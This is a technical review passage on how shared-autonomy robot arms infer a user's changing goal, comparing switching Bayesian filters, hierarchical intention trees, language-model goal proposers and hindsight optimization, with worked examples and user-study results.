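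Δ is a probability per step, so its meaning depends on the length of the step. In the example, a step is one push. A filter that runs 50 times a second makes 25 updates during a half-second push. It forgets at the same speed if λ is the 25th root of 0.8, which makes Δ about 0.0044. Keeping Δ = 0.1 at 50 updates a second would imply that people change their goal every fifth of a second on average.

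### Predictors that ignore the past or never let go of it

Jain and Argall compared their filter with two predictors from earlier shared-autonomy systems. One is memoryless and gives each goal a score of

c(g) = max(0, 1 − d/D),

where d is the hand's distance from the goal and D is 1 metre, the full reach of their arm. Only the present position counts. The scores are not probabilities, and if confidence is simply the difference between the best two, the hand has to be 30 centimetres closer to one object than to any other before confidence reaches 0.3. On a crowded table that may not happen until the end of the reach.

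The other is Dragan and Srinivasa's predictor, which compares the route from the start s to a goal through the hand's present position x with the best direct route. It uses the whole path and assumes a single goal. Under its maximum-entropy user model, the system would in principle have to add up every way of reaching the goal from x and every way of reaching it from s. Laplace's method replaces each sum with its largest term, the cheapest path:

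P(g | path so far) ∝ P(g) × exp(−c_g(path so far) − c_g(best path from x to g)) / exp(−c_g(best path from s to g))

Jain and Argall use plain distance as the cost. The cost of the path so far is then the same for every goal and cancels, which leaves

P(g | path so far) ∝ P(g) × exp(d(s, g) − d(x, g)).

The starting point is the only part of the history that affects the estimate. A goal becomes more probable the closer the hand has moved to it since the start, so a user who changes their mind has to undo that progress. If the hand started midway between A and B and moved 30 centimetres towards A, the user has to move it back 30 centimetres before the two goals are equally probable.

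The memoryless predictor has a similar weakness despite its name, because the hand's position depends on where the user has been steering.

In the first of Jain and Argall's comparisons, an expert drove the arm with a joystick, and 12 people watched the arm replay 30 recordings of these movements. Each layout had two to four objects. The arm headed for one object throughout in 22 recordings and changed course for another in the other eight. The watchers named the object they thought the arm was going for, or said they were not sure, and could change their answer at any time. The filter that combined distance with joystick direction was both correct and confident for the largest share of the time, with and without a switch. It did better than the watchers, who preferred being unsure to being wrong. The memoryless predictor was unsure until close to the end of most recordings, and it was right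 least often and also wrong least often.

The same 12 people then drove the arm themselves. In one extra trial per task, they changed goal partway and pressed a button when they did. The full-history predictor was correct more of the time when the goal stayed the same, and the combined filter was correct more of the time when it switched, but neither difference was statistically significant. After a switch, the full-history predictor gave high probabilities to the wrong goal, and the combined filter scored significantly better on log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes.

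We would expect this pattern if Δ were responsible, but the experiment cannot establish that. The combined filter also used the joystick direction, which the full-history predictor lacked and which responds immediately when the user changes their mind. Jain and Argall did not run their filter with the same signals and Δ = 0, which would have isolated the effect of allowing for a switch.

### The changing goal in cognitive science

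Cognitive scientists had earlier built a similar model to explain how people infer each other's goals. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) starts with a woman who walks down a street, stops, turns and runs back the way she came. An observer might decide that she is behaving erratically on her way to a single destination, that she has changed her mind, or that she has finished an errand and is heading to the next one. In the model, the observer assumes that a person is noisily rational and infers the person's goal from their movements. Jain and Argall took their noisily rational user from this work.

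Baker and colleagues turned each explanation of the woman's behaviour into a model. The fixed-goal model assumes a person pursues one goal until they reach it, so it treats any detour as noise. The changing-goal model adds a probability γ that the goal changes after each action. The subgoal model lets the person visit one place on the way to the final goal. For comparison, they added a last-move rule, which guesses that the goal is the object the most recent movement pointed towards. They treat this rule as the changing-goal model with γ = 1.

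γ does the same job as Δ, but the two numbers probably do not match. At γ = 1 each goal is independent of the one before, which suggests that γ is the probability of drawing a new goal from all the candidates, the present one included. On that reading Δ = γ(n − 1)/n, and γ = 1 corresponds to the upper limit of Δ rather than to Δ = 1.

The researchers tested the models with animations of a dot moving through a simple maze. They told participants that the dot was an alien heading for one of three lettered goals. In the first experiment, 16 people judged at various points which goal the alien was pursuing. In the second, another 16 saw the path up to the last judgement point, just short of the goal, and judged which goal the alien had had in mind at an earlier point. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, an earlier conference paper by Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, also tests models on these two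 kinds of judgement. In the third, 23 people watched one or more complete paths by the same alien and predicted its route from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's judgements, cross-validated so that models with more parameters gain no unfair advantage.

| Model | Goal at this moment | Goal at an earlier moment | Path from a new start |
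|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment the changing-goal model beats the last-move rule by only 0.01, because most paths point clearly to one goal and nearly any model gets them right. The models differ on a few paths where a wall with a gap stands between the alien and the goals, and the alien goes around the wall. Someone heading for B would have gone through the gap, so at the tenth step people rated A almost twice as likely as B, although the latest moves fitted both equally well. The last-move rule cannot use the detour, so it rated the two about the same. At the eleventh step the alien turned towards B, and people changed their answer at once. The fixed-goal model still favoured A, and the subgoal model shifted only weakly towards B. The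 changing-goal model matched people at both steps because it kept the old evidence while the new evidence was ambiguous and discounted the old evidence when the new evidence was strong.

The second experiment is weaker evidence for changing goals than its correlations suggest. The fixed-goal and subgoal models assume one goal for the whole path, so they give the same answer at every point along it and were bound to do badly if people's answers varied at all. The instructions also described scientists who were "not sure how the aliens decide where to go", which may have encouraged people to think of changes. Baker and colleagues suggest that this wording may have led people to expect a noisier alien, and that the task itself may have made them more likely to infer switches.

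The third experiment shows where a switching probability fails. Several example paths bent through the same spot from different starting points, and people concluded that the alien meant to go there and would do so again. The changing-goal model treats each bend as a change of goal, so it predicts more arbitrary changes instead of another visit to that spot. A robot arm faces the same ambiguity when a user fetches a lid on the way to a pot. A filter with a constant Δ can follow the user to the lid, but it has no basis for predicting that the pot comes next.

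### Where Δ comes from

Baker and colleagues estimated γ, their counterpart to Δ, by fitting it to people's judgements. For almost the same paths, the best value was 0.25 when people judged the goal as the path unfolded and 0.65 when they judged it afterwards. With three goals, these would correspond to a Δ of about 0.17 and 0.43. Neither value is suitable for a robot, because they measure how readily observers infer a switch, not how often people switch. The difference between them also suggests that no single value describes the observers. In each of the three experiments, the model that best matched people's judgements also best explained the paths they had seen, so people may adapt their assumptions about switching to the behaviour they observe.

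Robot designers usually set the transition probability by hand. Jain and Argall use 0.1 for every user and task, and name this choice as a topic for future work. Huang, Mun and colleagues (2022) use the same rule in *Hierarchical Intention Tracking for Robust Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Assembly Tasks* for a robot that helps a person assemble connectors, although that robot moves by itself while the person works beside it. They fix the probability that the person stays with a goal from one update to the next, with updates less than 0.2 seconds apart. Their robot tracks which part the person is working on and, at a higher level, whether the person wants to work undisturbed or to guide the robot by hand. The probability of staying is larger at the higher level because people change that kind of intention less often.

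Huang and colleagues introduced the transition because a filter with a fixed intention can converge on one step of the assembly before the next begins. They also keep a non-zero probability for parts the person has already aligned, since the robot sometimes fails and the person has to redo the part. Their pilot study compared the whole system with versions that always left the person alone or always let the person guide the robot, so it did not test the staying probability.

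A designer can estimate Δ from labelled recordings by dividing the number of switches by the number of steps, but suitable labels are hard to get. Jain and Argall's participants marked their switches with a button, but they switched once per task because the researchers had told them to, so a rate counted from those trials would not show how often people switch at home. Fitting a hidden Markov model to recordings does not automatically produce Δ either. Fuchs and Belardinelli's models, trained on gaze, generalised to new users and new arrangements of objects, but the transitions they learn are between patterns of looking within one intention.

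Δ can also be estimated without labels, by choosing the value that makes the recorded inputs most probable. At each step, the filter already divides by a total to make the beliefs add up to 1, and the product of these totals is the probability of the whole recording. For the twenty pushes in the table, ten left and ten right, Δ = 0.1 makes the recording about 33 times as probable as Δ = 0 does. For a user who pushes left all twenty times, Δ = 0 makes it about five times as probable as Δ = 0.1 does. Over many trials of these two kinds, Δ = 0.1 would fit better than Δ = 0 if more than about three in ten contained a switch. The same calculation would find a smaller non-zero value for users who switch less often. The estimate depends on accurate likelihoods, because a user model that underestimates slips will make ordinary clumsiness look like frequent switching.

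### Goals that last longer than one step

A constant Δ also implies something about how long people keep a goal. The probability that a goal lasts exactly k steps is

P(k) = (1 − Δ)^(k−1) Δ,

the geometric distribution, with a mean of 1/Δ steps. At Δ = 0.1 the mean is ten steps, but the single most probable duration is one step, half of all goals end within seven, and about 12% last longer than twenty. That is an odd description of someone reaching for a cup. Few people give up a goal immediately after choosing it, and most keep it about as long as the reach takes.

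A semi-Markov model replaces Δ with a probability h(d) of switching that depends on d, the number of steps the user has already pursued the goal. The filter then tracks goal and duration together. For a goal that continues, the update is

b_t(g, d + 1) ∝ P(o_t | g) × (1 − h(d)) × b_{t−1}(g, d),

and for a goal the user has just taken up it is

b_t(g, 1) ∝ P(o_t | g) × Σ_{g′ ≠ g} Σ_d h(d) b_{t−1}(g′, d) / (n − 1).

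Summing b_t(g, d) over all durations d gives the belief in g. If h(d) is the same for every d, the result is the ordinary filter. If h(d) is small when d is small, a twitch towards the old goal just after a switch undoes less of the new belief, but the filter is also slower to follow a user who switched by mistake and goes straight back.

Each goal now needs one number for every possible duration, so four goals tracked for up to 100 steps take 400 numbers instead of four. A computer can easily update 400 numbers 50 times a second. Finding enough recorded switches to estimate a whole curve h(d) is harder, and even the single number Δ is usually a guess.

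The chance of a switch may depend on events more than on elapsed time. A user whose gripper has just closed on a bottle is about to want something else, however long the reach took, but a constant Δ assigns that moment the same 10% chance of a switch as any other. The transition model in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* accounts for such events by making the next set of goals depend on the scene's state and on which goals the user has already completed or rejected.

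## Goals that follow a task and goals that are not on the list

The filter needs a list of candidate goals in advance, and it assumes that a user who drops one goal is equally likely to turn to any of the others. But in a kitchen, a user who has just put a pan on the stove is more likely to want the oil than the sponge, and a visitor may put something on the counter that is not on the list. Researchers have tried replacing the equal probabilities with hierarchies of goals, and the fixed list with goals that the system proposes while the user works.

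### A tree of intentions

In 2022, Huang and colleagues built a robot that shares a table with a person assembling four pairs of electrical connectors. The person chooses the connectors in any order and lines up the two halves of each, and the robot presses them together, which takes more force. Sometimes the robot presses in slightly the wrong place, or the table shakes a half loose. The person then takes hold of the arm and guides it back to the part. The robot therefore tracks both which part the person is working on and whether the person wants to be left alone (coexistence) or to guide the arm (cooperation).

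*Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (Huang, Mun and colleagues, 2025) arranges these intentions in a tree, where each lower intention belongs to exactly one above it. Coexistence has five intentions below it: one for each of the four parts and one for the preparation area where the loose halves lie. Cooperation has one, failure recovery, and its target is the robot's hand because the person reaches there to take hold.

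The uniform switching rule now applies only among intentions with the same parent, with a staying probability κ, which equals 1 − Δ. A person who stops aligning part 2 to guide the arm must also change the upper-level intention, and the upper level has its own κ.

Belief passes between the levels in both directions at every update. First, each branch runs its own filter as if its parent were certainly true, which gives, for example, the probability of part 1 given coexistence. The parent then gets a likelihood by averaging over its children:

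P(o | parent) = Σ_child P(o | child) P(child | parent)

The upper level uses this likelihood in its own switching and Bayes steps. The result then goes back down to the lower level, where each child's probability becomes P(child | parent) × P(parent).

Suppose that, before a new camera frame, the system gives coexistence 60% and cooperation 40%, and that within coexistence it gives part 1 80% and the other four places 20% between them. The person's wrist then moves in a way that has a likelihood of 1 if the goal is part 1, 0.5 if it is one of the other places and 1.8 if it is the robot's hand. The likelihood for coexistence is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The likelihood for cooperation is twice that, so the belief in cooperation rises from 40% to 57%. Within coexistence, part 1 rises to 89%, or 38% overall. If the person was not in fact reaching towards the robot, the system still has a good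 estimate of which part they were working on.

In 2022 Huang and colleagues expected people to change the upper intention less often than the lower one. The 2025 system uses κ = 0.99 for both, with 30 updates a second, which implies that an intention lasts 3.3 seconds on average. The filter also still treats sibling goals as equally likely. A person who has just aligned part 1 usually has to fetch the next half from the preparation area, but the filter treats that as no more likely than a direct move to part 3. The tree groups the goals without ordering them, and the 2022 paper leaves learning the order from recordings to future work. Aarno and Kragic's older model did learn from recordings which subtask tends to follow which.

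### Following the person to the next step

Most of the robot's knowledge about the task is in rules outside the filter. When the belief in one part stays above 0.8 for two seconds, the robot concludes that the person is aligning that part, and when the belief falls below 0.25, it concludes that they have finished. It then presses the finished parts once each, in the order the person aligned them. A hand that passes over a part on its way elsewhere doesn't stay long enough to count as aligning it. If the belief in cooperation exceeds 0.9 for half a second, the robot stops avoiding the person and moves towards their wrist so that they can take hold of the robot.

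The robot can mistake a hand that merely passes close to the arm for one reaching toward it. To catch this error, the 2025 system switches to a second tree while the robot is approaching. This tree has the same lower-level goals but sorts them into "normal" (the person is still reaching for the robot) and "abnormal" (the person is heading somewhere else). If the belief that the person is heading for a part or the preparation area stays above 0.8 for a second, the robot turns back and resumes its own work. Both trees use the same movement model, so the improvement comes from checking the guess while the robot acts on it, not from a new kind of evidence.

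Ten people tried four versions of the robot, six times each, and the researchers kept 236 of the 240 trials.

| Version | Completion time (s) | Failed assemblies per trial | Person's average force (N) | Person's energy (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence only | 103 | 1.84 | none | none |
| Cooperation only | 64 | 0 | 9.4 | 31.8 |
| One tree, no check | 171 | 0 | 1.3 | 13.4 |
| Switching trees | 167 | 0 | 1.0 | 8.9 |

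The trees saved the person effort but not time. The robot moves slowly when it works near a person, and the coexistence-only version finished sooner partly because it left nearly two of the four connectors unassembled. In the 2022 pilot, with five people, the tree system also took longer than constant hand guidance, 97 seconds against 35, but the person spent about a quarter as much energy.

The evidence for the second tree is weaker. In trials with at least one misreading, people used 9.3 joules with it and 20.5 without it, but the standard errors were 7.4 and 9.5. The ratings differed more clearly. On a five-point scale for recognising whether they wanted to interact, people gave the switching trees 4.7 and the single tree 3.7, a significant difference. Neither study compared the trees with an ordinary filter over the same six goals, so neither shows how much the hierarchy itself contributes.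 The hierarchy has only one goal under cooperation, so such a filter might do nearly as well.

The beliefs in this system are not calibrated, so a belief of 0.8 need not be right 80% of the time. The researchers loosened their original movement model because it made the beliefs swing too sharply. They also gave the model a noise variance of 0.5 for fast movements. If that is in square metres, like the other variances, the standard deviation is about 70 centimetres, although the wrist moves only a few centimetres between updates. The thresholds are therefore tuned triggers, not measures of how often the system is right. The system also cannot conclude that the person wants none of the six goals, because their probabilities always add up to 1. If a person reached for a cup of coffee, the filter would rate the nearest part as the most probable goal. Huang and colleagues name the fixed set of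 intentions as a limitation.

### Building the list from a camera

For simple grasping, a robot can build its list of possible goals from camera images of the table. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025) put a depth camera on the wrist of a Kinova arm. Their system, VOSA, removes the table from the image, counts the objects with an off-the-shelf detector, and divides the remaining points into that many clusters. The centre of each cluster becomes a possible goal. The list changes when someone moves, adds or removes an object, but the system stops updating it when the robot's hand is too close for the camera to measure depth.

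VOSA then scores each goal with

c(g) = 0.3 (u_human · u_g) + 0.7 exp(−d),

where u_g is a unit step towards the goal and d is the distance to it. This score has no memory. That makes a changing list easy to handle, because a new object needs no starting probability and a vanished one leaves no belief to redistribute. However, the hand's position dominates the score, with the same weakness after a goal switch as other distance-based predictors.

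In a study with 18 users, VOSA matched a system that knew all the possible goals in advance, and it took less effort and time than the alternatives when the goals were not all known in advance. However, the goals were only objects to grasp, and the researchers gave the system the places where objects could go. A cluster of points also doesn't show whether the user wants to pick up a sponge, wipe a plate with it or put it away.

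### Goals as particles

*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* handles such goals by treating shared autonomy as a particle filter. A particle filter represents a belief as a set of weighted guesses, called particles, and regularly replaces the set with better guesses. Here each particle is a goal, written as an action and an object, such as "open (oven)". The weights add up to 1 and represent the belief about which goal the user has.

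A large language model (LLM) supplies the particles. It receives a written description of the scene and a history of the goals that the user has completed or rejected, and the system asks it many times in parallel for a likely next goal. Another LLM step groups proposals that mean the same thing. The system goes through the proposals one at a time and estimates how much of the range of likely goals it has covered, using a formula known as the Good–Turing estimator:

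coverage = 1 − (number of goals proposed exactly once) / (number of proposals so far)

The system stops collecting proposals when the coverage reaches 0.95. Suppose that, of ten proposals, six are to open the oven, three to pick up the sponge and one to pick up a mug. The coverage is 0.9, so the system continues. If the eleventh proposal is the mug again, no goal has appeared only once and the coverage is 1. The list then has three goals, with starting weights of 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. Taken literally, the rule would also end the process after two identical proposals, with only one goal on the list, so a working version presumably needs a minimum number of proposals.

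The helper then uses the user's inputs to update the weights by Bayes' rule. The likelihood is proportional to exp(β (cos + 1)), where cos is the cosine between the user's command and the helper's command for that goal. If β were 1, and the user pushed straight towards the sponge and at right angles to the routes to the oven and the mug, each observation would multiply the sponge's odds by 2.7. Three observations would raise its weight from 27% to 88%. Once a weight passes 80%, the helper starts assisting with α = 0.1. The LLM revises the list in the background, more slowly than the joystick loop runs, so a goal that has just become sensible can't receive any weight until the next list arrives.

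Between lists, the filter does not include a probability that the user switches goals. It limits overconfidence only by capping each weight at 0.95, which keeps the odds to at most 19 to 1. In the example with objects A and B, a user who had pushed left many times would need five pushes to the right to make B the more probable goal, compared with two for the filter with Δ = 0.1. A new list seems to change the weights much more, because the starting weights come from how often the LLM proposes each goal. As described, earlier joystick inputs affect the new list only through the history that the LLM reads. The proposal counts also don't measure how often people want each goal, so the starting weights are no better calibrated than the beliefs in the tree.

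If the cosine is negative for every goal on the list, the system selects none of them and leaves the user in full control. The LLM uses this result in its next proposals. This test can detect a wrong list, but it is lenient, because a push within 90 degrees of any candidate passes. With A and B on opposite sides of the hand, every push passes. A user heading for an unlisted cup next to A would look like a user heading for A.

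The small α limits both the harm from a wrong guess and the help from a correct one. If the helper is wrong and the user pushes directly against it, the hand still moves the user's way at 80% of full speed. With Jain and Argall's maximum share of 0.7, the hand would move against the user.

Twelve people tested the system on tabletop tasks that it had not been told about. They compared it with plain joystick control, Casper, and SAPS. SAPS blends the user's commands with those of a pretrained robot policy and, unlike the others, had users state their goal aloud. On tasks for which the robot already had suitable skills, the particle filter succeeded more often and took less total time than Casper and SAPS. It succeeded about as often and took about as long as plain joystick control, but users spent less of that time operating the joystick. Eleven of the twelve preferred the particle filter.

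The system began unfamiliar tasks with no skills, so the user had to steer through the whole first attempt. An LLM then used that attempt to write code for the next one. By the third attempt, every trial succeeded, compared with about 67% for SAPS. However, users repeated these tasks only with the particle-filter system, so some of the improvement may come from their own practice.

### Proposing a goal and waiting for a yes

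In *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025), one vision-language model lists plausible pairs of a skill and an object, and another picks a pair based on recent images of the robot's movement. To avoid low-confidence suggestions, the system runs the second model several times in parallel and suggests a pair only if enough of the answers agree. The user accepts or rejects the suggestion with a key press. If the user accepts, the robot carries out the whole skill by itself and then hands control back for the next step.

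These models add common sense about what people do with things. If a user moves a jar of pasta towards a laptop and a cooking pot, the pot is the more likely goal even when the laptop is closer. The same knowledge presumably makes the models less accurate when a user wants something unusual.

In a study with 13 able-bodied people and a mobile robot, Casper completed 89% of tasks, compared with 76% for manual control and 45% for a Bayesian filter that used only the gripper's distance from each object. That filter is the weaker of Jain and Argall's two filters. Casper did much worse in the particle-filter study, where users complained that it "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal". The two studies used different tasks and different underlying models, and in both the researchers' own system performed best.

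Agreement between parallel runs is a rough measure of confidence, since runs of one model can all make the same mistake. But Casper can withhold a suggestion when the runs disagree, which a filter with a fixed list of goals cannot do. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy improved with longer recordings of the user's steering and levelled off at around 100 time steps, so they used 100. The user must therefore steer for some time before each suggestion, and a recording that includes a goal switch mixes steering towards two goals.

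### Reading actions and missions from video

Picking up an apple can be the start of putting it on a plate or handing it to someone. In *I See What You Want*, Jia, Qu and colleagues (2026) therefore use video of a robot under a person's control to predict both the ongoing action, such as "pick up the apple", and the mission it is part of, such as "put the apple on the plate". Their Vision-Intention Model (VIM) receives four moments of video from each camera and a written list of the actions already completed in the current mission. It answers in free text, so it doesn't need a list of goals or a library of skills.

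The researchers collected 6,600 recordings and fine-tuned an open vision-language model on 5,500 of them to create VIM. Other models had divided the recordings into actions and missions, and people checked about half of the recordings. The researchers scored each prediction by converting it and the correct description into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measuring the similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. VIM averaged 0.825 for actions and 0.821 for missions, while the best of six other models reached 0.581 and 0.564. VIM's scores fell to 0.726 and 0.717 for actions whose descriptions did not appear in the training data.

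VIM already scored 0.776 on both at the start of an action, before any movement was visible. When the researchers replaced the four moments of video with one from the start, the averages fell only to 0.793 and 0.792. The scene and the list of completed actions apparently provide most of the information, and the user's movement adds a little. Relying on the scene and the list works well when the user takes the obvious next step, but a user who changes their mind may do something the scene doesn't suggest, and then movement is the only clue. The test could not measure how well VIM handles such changes, because it gave the model the start of each action instead of making it detect when one action ended and another began.

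Jia and colleagues pass the predicted mission to a vision-language-action policy, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot motion. The method assumes a single handover. VIM predicts the mission from the user's steering before the handover, the user approves it, and the mission remains the policy's instruction from then on.

The same procedure repeats at each handover. The user takes back control with a sensor glove, VIM uses only the video recorded since that moment, and the user must approve the new mission before the policy continues. In one task, users put a cherry, an apple and a banana on a plate this way, one mission after another. The policy doesn't check for a change of goal while it controls the robot, so the robot continues the old mission until the user intervenes.

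On five real tasks, with five trials each, users spent 35% less time steering with VIM than with GPT-4o in its place, and 40% less than with GPT-5.6 Luna. VIM answered in 0.7 to 0.8 seconds, while the other two took 1.9 to 3.5 seconds. Even VIM is slow compared with a filter that updates 30 or 50 times a second. The policy also moved more slowly than a skilled operator, so reducing steering time did not always shorten the task. VIM gives no calibrated confidence estimate, which Jia and colleagues call an open problem. It always produces a mission, and the system can tell that a mission is wrong only when the user refuses it.

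### Calibrated confidence on a short list

Confidence is easier to calibrate when the list is short. In *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control*, a vision-language model scores five fixed instructions. At first, its confidence differed from its accuracy by 40 percentage points on average because the model was very underconfident. Rescaling the scores with a single number fitted on separate data reduced the gap to 8 points and left accuracy at 79%.

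They then put the scores through a hidden Markov filter with Δ = 0.1, the value Jain and Argall chose. In one recording, the filter reduced the number of changes in the top instruction from 24 to 2. The robot also adopts a new instruction only after it has stayed probable for several updates. This removes false switches but also delays real ones. The filter may also undo some of the calibration, because it treats successive scores as separate evidence even though neighbouring video frames are almost identical.

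The user studies of these camera and language systems show that a system can track the user's goal as a task moves from one step to the next. This is a weaker test than having people change goals mid-movement, as Jain and Argall's participants did, and none of the studies was designed around such changes.

Twelve people used the filtered system to pick up, place and stack blocks, half the time with blocks that were unfamiliar to the robot. When the robot's share of control depended only on its confidence in the user's goal, they succeeded in 44% of trials, compared with 83% when they worked alone, because the robot was often confident about the goal but bad at reaching it. When its share also depended on how consistently its policy planned its own motion, they succeeded in 92%.

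## Choosing help while the goal is uncertain: hindsight optimization

An assistive robot has to turn its belief about the user's goal into motion. If a user is equally likely to want either of two cups at the far end of the table, a predict-then-act system does nothing, because neither cup is probable enough to act on. Yet the hand has to travel forward whichever cup the user wants. Hindsight optimization can help with that movement because it uses the probabilities of all the possible goals. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell applied it to robot arms in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), and their longer 2017 paper added more experiments.

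### If the helper knew the goal

Suppose first that the helper knows the user wants the cup. At each step the hand is at x, the user gives an input u, and the helper chooses the motion a that the arm executes. The helper should keep the total cost as low as possible until the hand reaches the cup. This is a Markov decision process, a planning problem in which the next position depends only on the present position and the chosen motion. The cost of choosing a is

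Q_g(x, u, a) = C_g(x, u, a) + V_g(x′),

where C_g is the cost of the present step, x′ is the next position and V_g(x′) is the cost-to-go from there if the helper moves as well as possible. The Q in the user model described how good an input was for the user. This one also depends on the helper's motion.

Javdani and colleagues give each step two costs. The first comes from their user model and is constant far from the target, falling to zero close to it. The second, |a − u|², is the squared difference between the motion the arm makes and the motion the joystick alone would have produced, and it discourages the helper from overruling the user. Costs in such problems don't usually depend on the user's input, but earlier studies had suggested that users like to stay in control.

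To calculate V_g, Javdani and colleagues assume that the user will let go of the joystick after the present step and the robot will finish the task alone, which they call "robot takes over". The assumption is false, since users keep steering, but it avoids having to simulate the user and the helper acting together all the way to the goal. The cost-to-go is then the cost of travelling straight to the target at a set speed, which can be calculated directly with a formula. It also doesn't depend on the model of the user, so a mistake in that model can distort the belief but not the cost of reaching each goal.

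### The goal as a hidden state

When the helper doesn't know the goal, the problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The state is the pair (x, g). The system observes the hand's position x but not the goal g, and it treats the user's inputs as evidence about g, using the same likelihoods as before.

The best strategy for a POMDP specifies a motion for every possible belief and accounts for the evidence later inputs will bring, but finding it takes far too long. If the user can give five different inputs at each step, there are 5^20, or about 95 trillion, possible sequences over the next 20 steps, and each may lead to a different belief. The system updates 50 times a second, so those 20 steps last 0.4 seconds. Javdani and colleagues cite a proof by Fern and Tadepalli that even a much simpler problem, in which an assistant suggests actions and the user accepts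 or rejects them, is PSPACE-complete, a class of problems with no known efficient algorithm. Fern and Tadepalli also showed that a simple greedy rule loses only a limited amount compared with the best strategy, which is a reason to look for a good approximation.

### Swapping the minimum and the average

Let J_g(π) be the expected total cost of following strategy π when the goal is g. The lowest cost the helper can achieve with belief b is

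V*(b) = min_π Σ_g b(g) J_g(π).

The helper has to choose one strategy before it knows the goal, so the minimum stands outside the sum. Hindsight optimization moves it inside:

V(b) = Σ_g b(g) min_π J_g(π) = E_g[V_g(x)].

The planner finds the best strategy for each goal separately, as if the true goal were about to be revealed. It only has to solve the known-goal problem once per goal and average the results.

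V(b) is a lower bound on the true cost V*(b), because choosing a separate strategy for each goal can't cost more than using one strategy for all of them. Suppose the hand is midway between objects A and B, three steps from each, with a belief of 1/2 in both. Both costs-to-go are 3, so hindsight optimization estimates a cost of 3. A helper that learned nothing from the user's inputs would have to try one object first, say A, and travel six steps to B if the user didn't take it. Its cost would be 3 or 9 with equal probability, an average of 6. The true cost lies between 3 and 6, and it is closer to 3 the sooner the user's inputs reveal the goal.

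Javdani and colleagues describe a planner by Hauser that makes the opposite approximation, that no further information will come. It looks for the path with the lowest expected cost under that assumption, follows it for a while, and then replans with the updated belief. To make this fast enough, Hauser assumed that cost is squared distance, whereas hindsight optimization works with any cost function for which a designer can compute the cost-to-go.

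To choose a motion, the helper minimises

Q(b, u, a) = E_g[Q_g(x, u, a)] = Σ_g b(g) Q_g(x, u, a).

The helper must choose one motion a for all goals, so it still has to compromise on the present step. The calculation treats the goal as known only from the next step onward. An underestimate does little harm if it is about the same for every motion, since the helper only needs to know which motion is best.

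### Help before the goal is known

With the cost function above, and a straight-line approximation of V_g over one short step, minimising Q gives

a = u + k Σ_g b(g) n_g.

Here n_g is an arrow of length 1 pointing from the hand towards goal g, and k is the speed at which the helper would move towards a goal it was certain of. The arm executes the user's command plus the average of the velocities the helper would use for each goal, weighted by the belief.

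The table applies this formula, with k = 1, to two layouts. In the first, A is directly to the left of the hand and B directly to the right. In the second, both are 40 centimetres ahead, with A 30 centimetres to the left and B 30 centimetres to the right. The second column shows what Jain and Argall's blending rule would do with the same belief.

| Belief in A | Helper's share α under blending | Help, objects on opposite sides | Help, both objects ahead |
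|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | none | 0.80 forward |
| 0.65 | 0 | 0.30 left | 0.80 forward, 0.18 left |
| 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.60 left | 0.80 forward, 0.36 left |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.90 left | 0.80 forward, 0.54 left |

When the objects are on opposite sides, the pulls cancel at a belief of 1/2, and help then grows in proportion to confidence, much like blending without a threshold. When both objects are ahead, the sideways pulls cancel but the forward pulls add up, so the helper can move at 80% of its full speed even when both objects are equally likely to be the goal. As the hand gets closer, the directions to the two objects spread apart. Forward help drops to 32% of full speed with 10 centimetres left, and to zero when the hand is level with the objects. If the user gives no input, the hand stops between A and B.

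Hindsight optimization adds its help to the user's command, whereas blending also scales the command down. The difference matters after a goal switch. If a user pushes at full speed towards B while the belief in A is still 95% and the objects are on opposite sides of the hand, the hand moves towards A at 0.4 of full speed under Jain and Argall's rule, but towards B at 0.37 under hindsight optimization with k = 0.7. As long as k is below 1, the hand always moves in the direction of a full-speed push, though it may not follow a weak or slow input.

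The pull also weakens close to a target, because the cost gets smaller there. If it starts to weaken 10 centimetres from A, and the belief is 80% for A and 20% for B, then on the line between them the pulls balance 2.5 centimetres short of A. A robot acting alone would stay there until the belief changed.

### Several grasps for one object

A cup can be grasped by its handle or its rim, and averaging over those two targets would send the hand to a point between them, where it could grasp neither. Javdani and colleagues therefore take the minimum over targets and the average only over goals:

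V_g(x) = min_κ V_κ(x),

where κ stands for a target. They prove that this is the exact cost-to-go for a goal that any of its targets satisfies, provided that motions have predictable results. Heading for the goal can't cost more than heading for any one of its targets, and since the hand ends up at one of them, it can't cost less than the cheapest. The system can then compute each grasp pose separately, and in one of their examples a ball has 16.

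Taking the minimum also handles users who keep the same goal but change their mind about where to grasp it, as some of Herlant and colleagues' participants did. Once the user has steered the hand to where the cup's rim is easier to reach than its handle, the helper heads for the rim, without any change in its belief that the cup is the goal.

### Grasping with ten people

Javdani and colleagues tested the method against predict-then-act blending with ten participants, nine of them men. All had experience with robots but not with this system. A canteen, a block and a cup stood on a table in front of the arm. One joystick moved the hand horizontally, another moved it up and down, and a button closed the gripper. Each participant picked up each object once with each method.

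Both methods used the same predictions, but hindsight optimization helped from the start. The amount of help from blending depended on the hand's distance from the nearest target and was zero beyond a set distance, so the user had to steer the first part of each reach alone.

Participants finished significantly faster with hindsight optimization than with blending (p = 0.006) and gave significantly less joystick input (p = 0.021). The trials that took longest with blending improved the most. One participant changed strategy completely, letting the robot do most of the task and only correcting its direction. This participant never pushed towards the objects in any of the three trials, because the robot's forward motion suited every object.

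But in a survey, participants agreed more strongly that they felt in control with blending, and they didn't prefer hindsight optimization, the faster method. They rated how much they would like to use each system from 1 to 7, giving blending an average of 4.9 and hindsight optimization 4.1. When they compared the two directly, on a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer hindsight optimization), the average was 2.9. Both results lean towards blending, but neither was statistically significant with ten people. Javdani and colleagues had expected people to prefer hindsight optimization, since earlier studies had found that people would give up control for speed. One participant complained that the arm "did things that I was not expecting".

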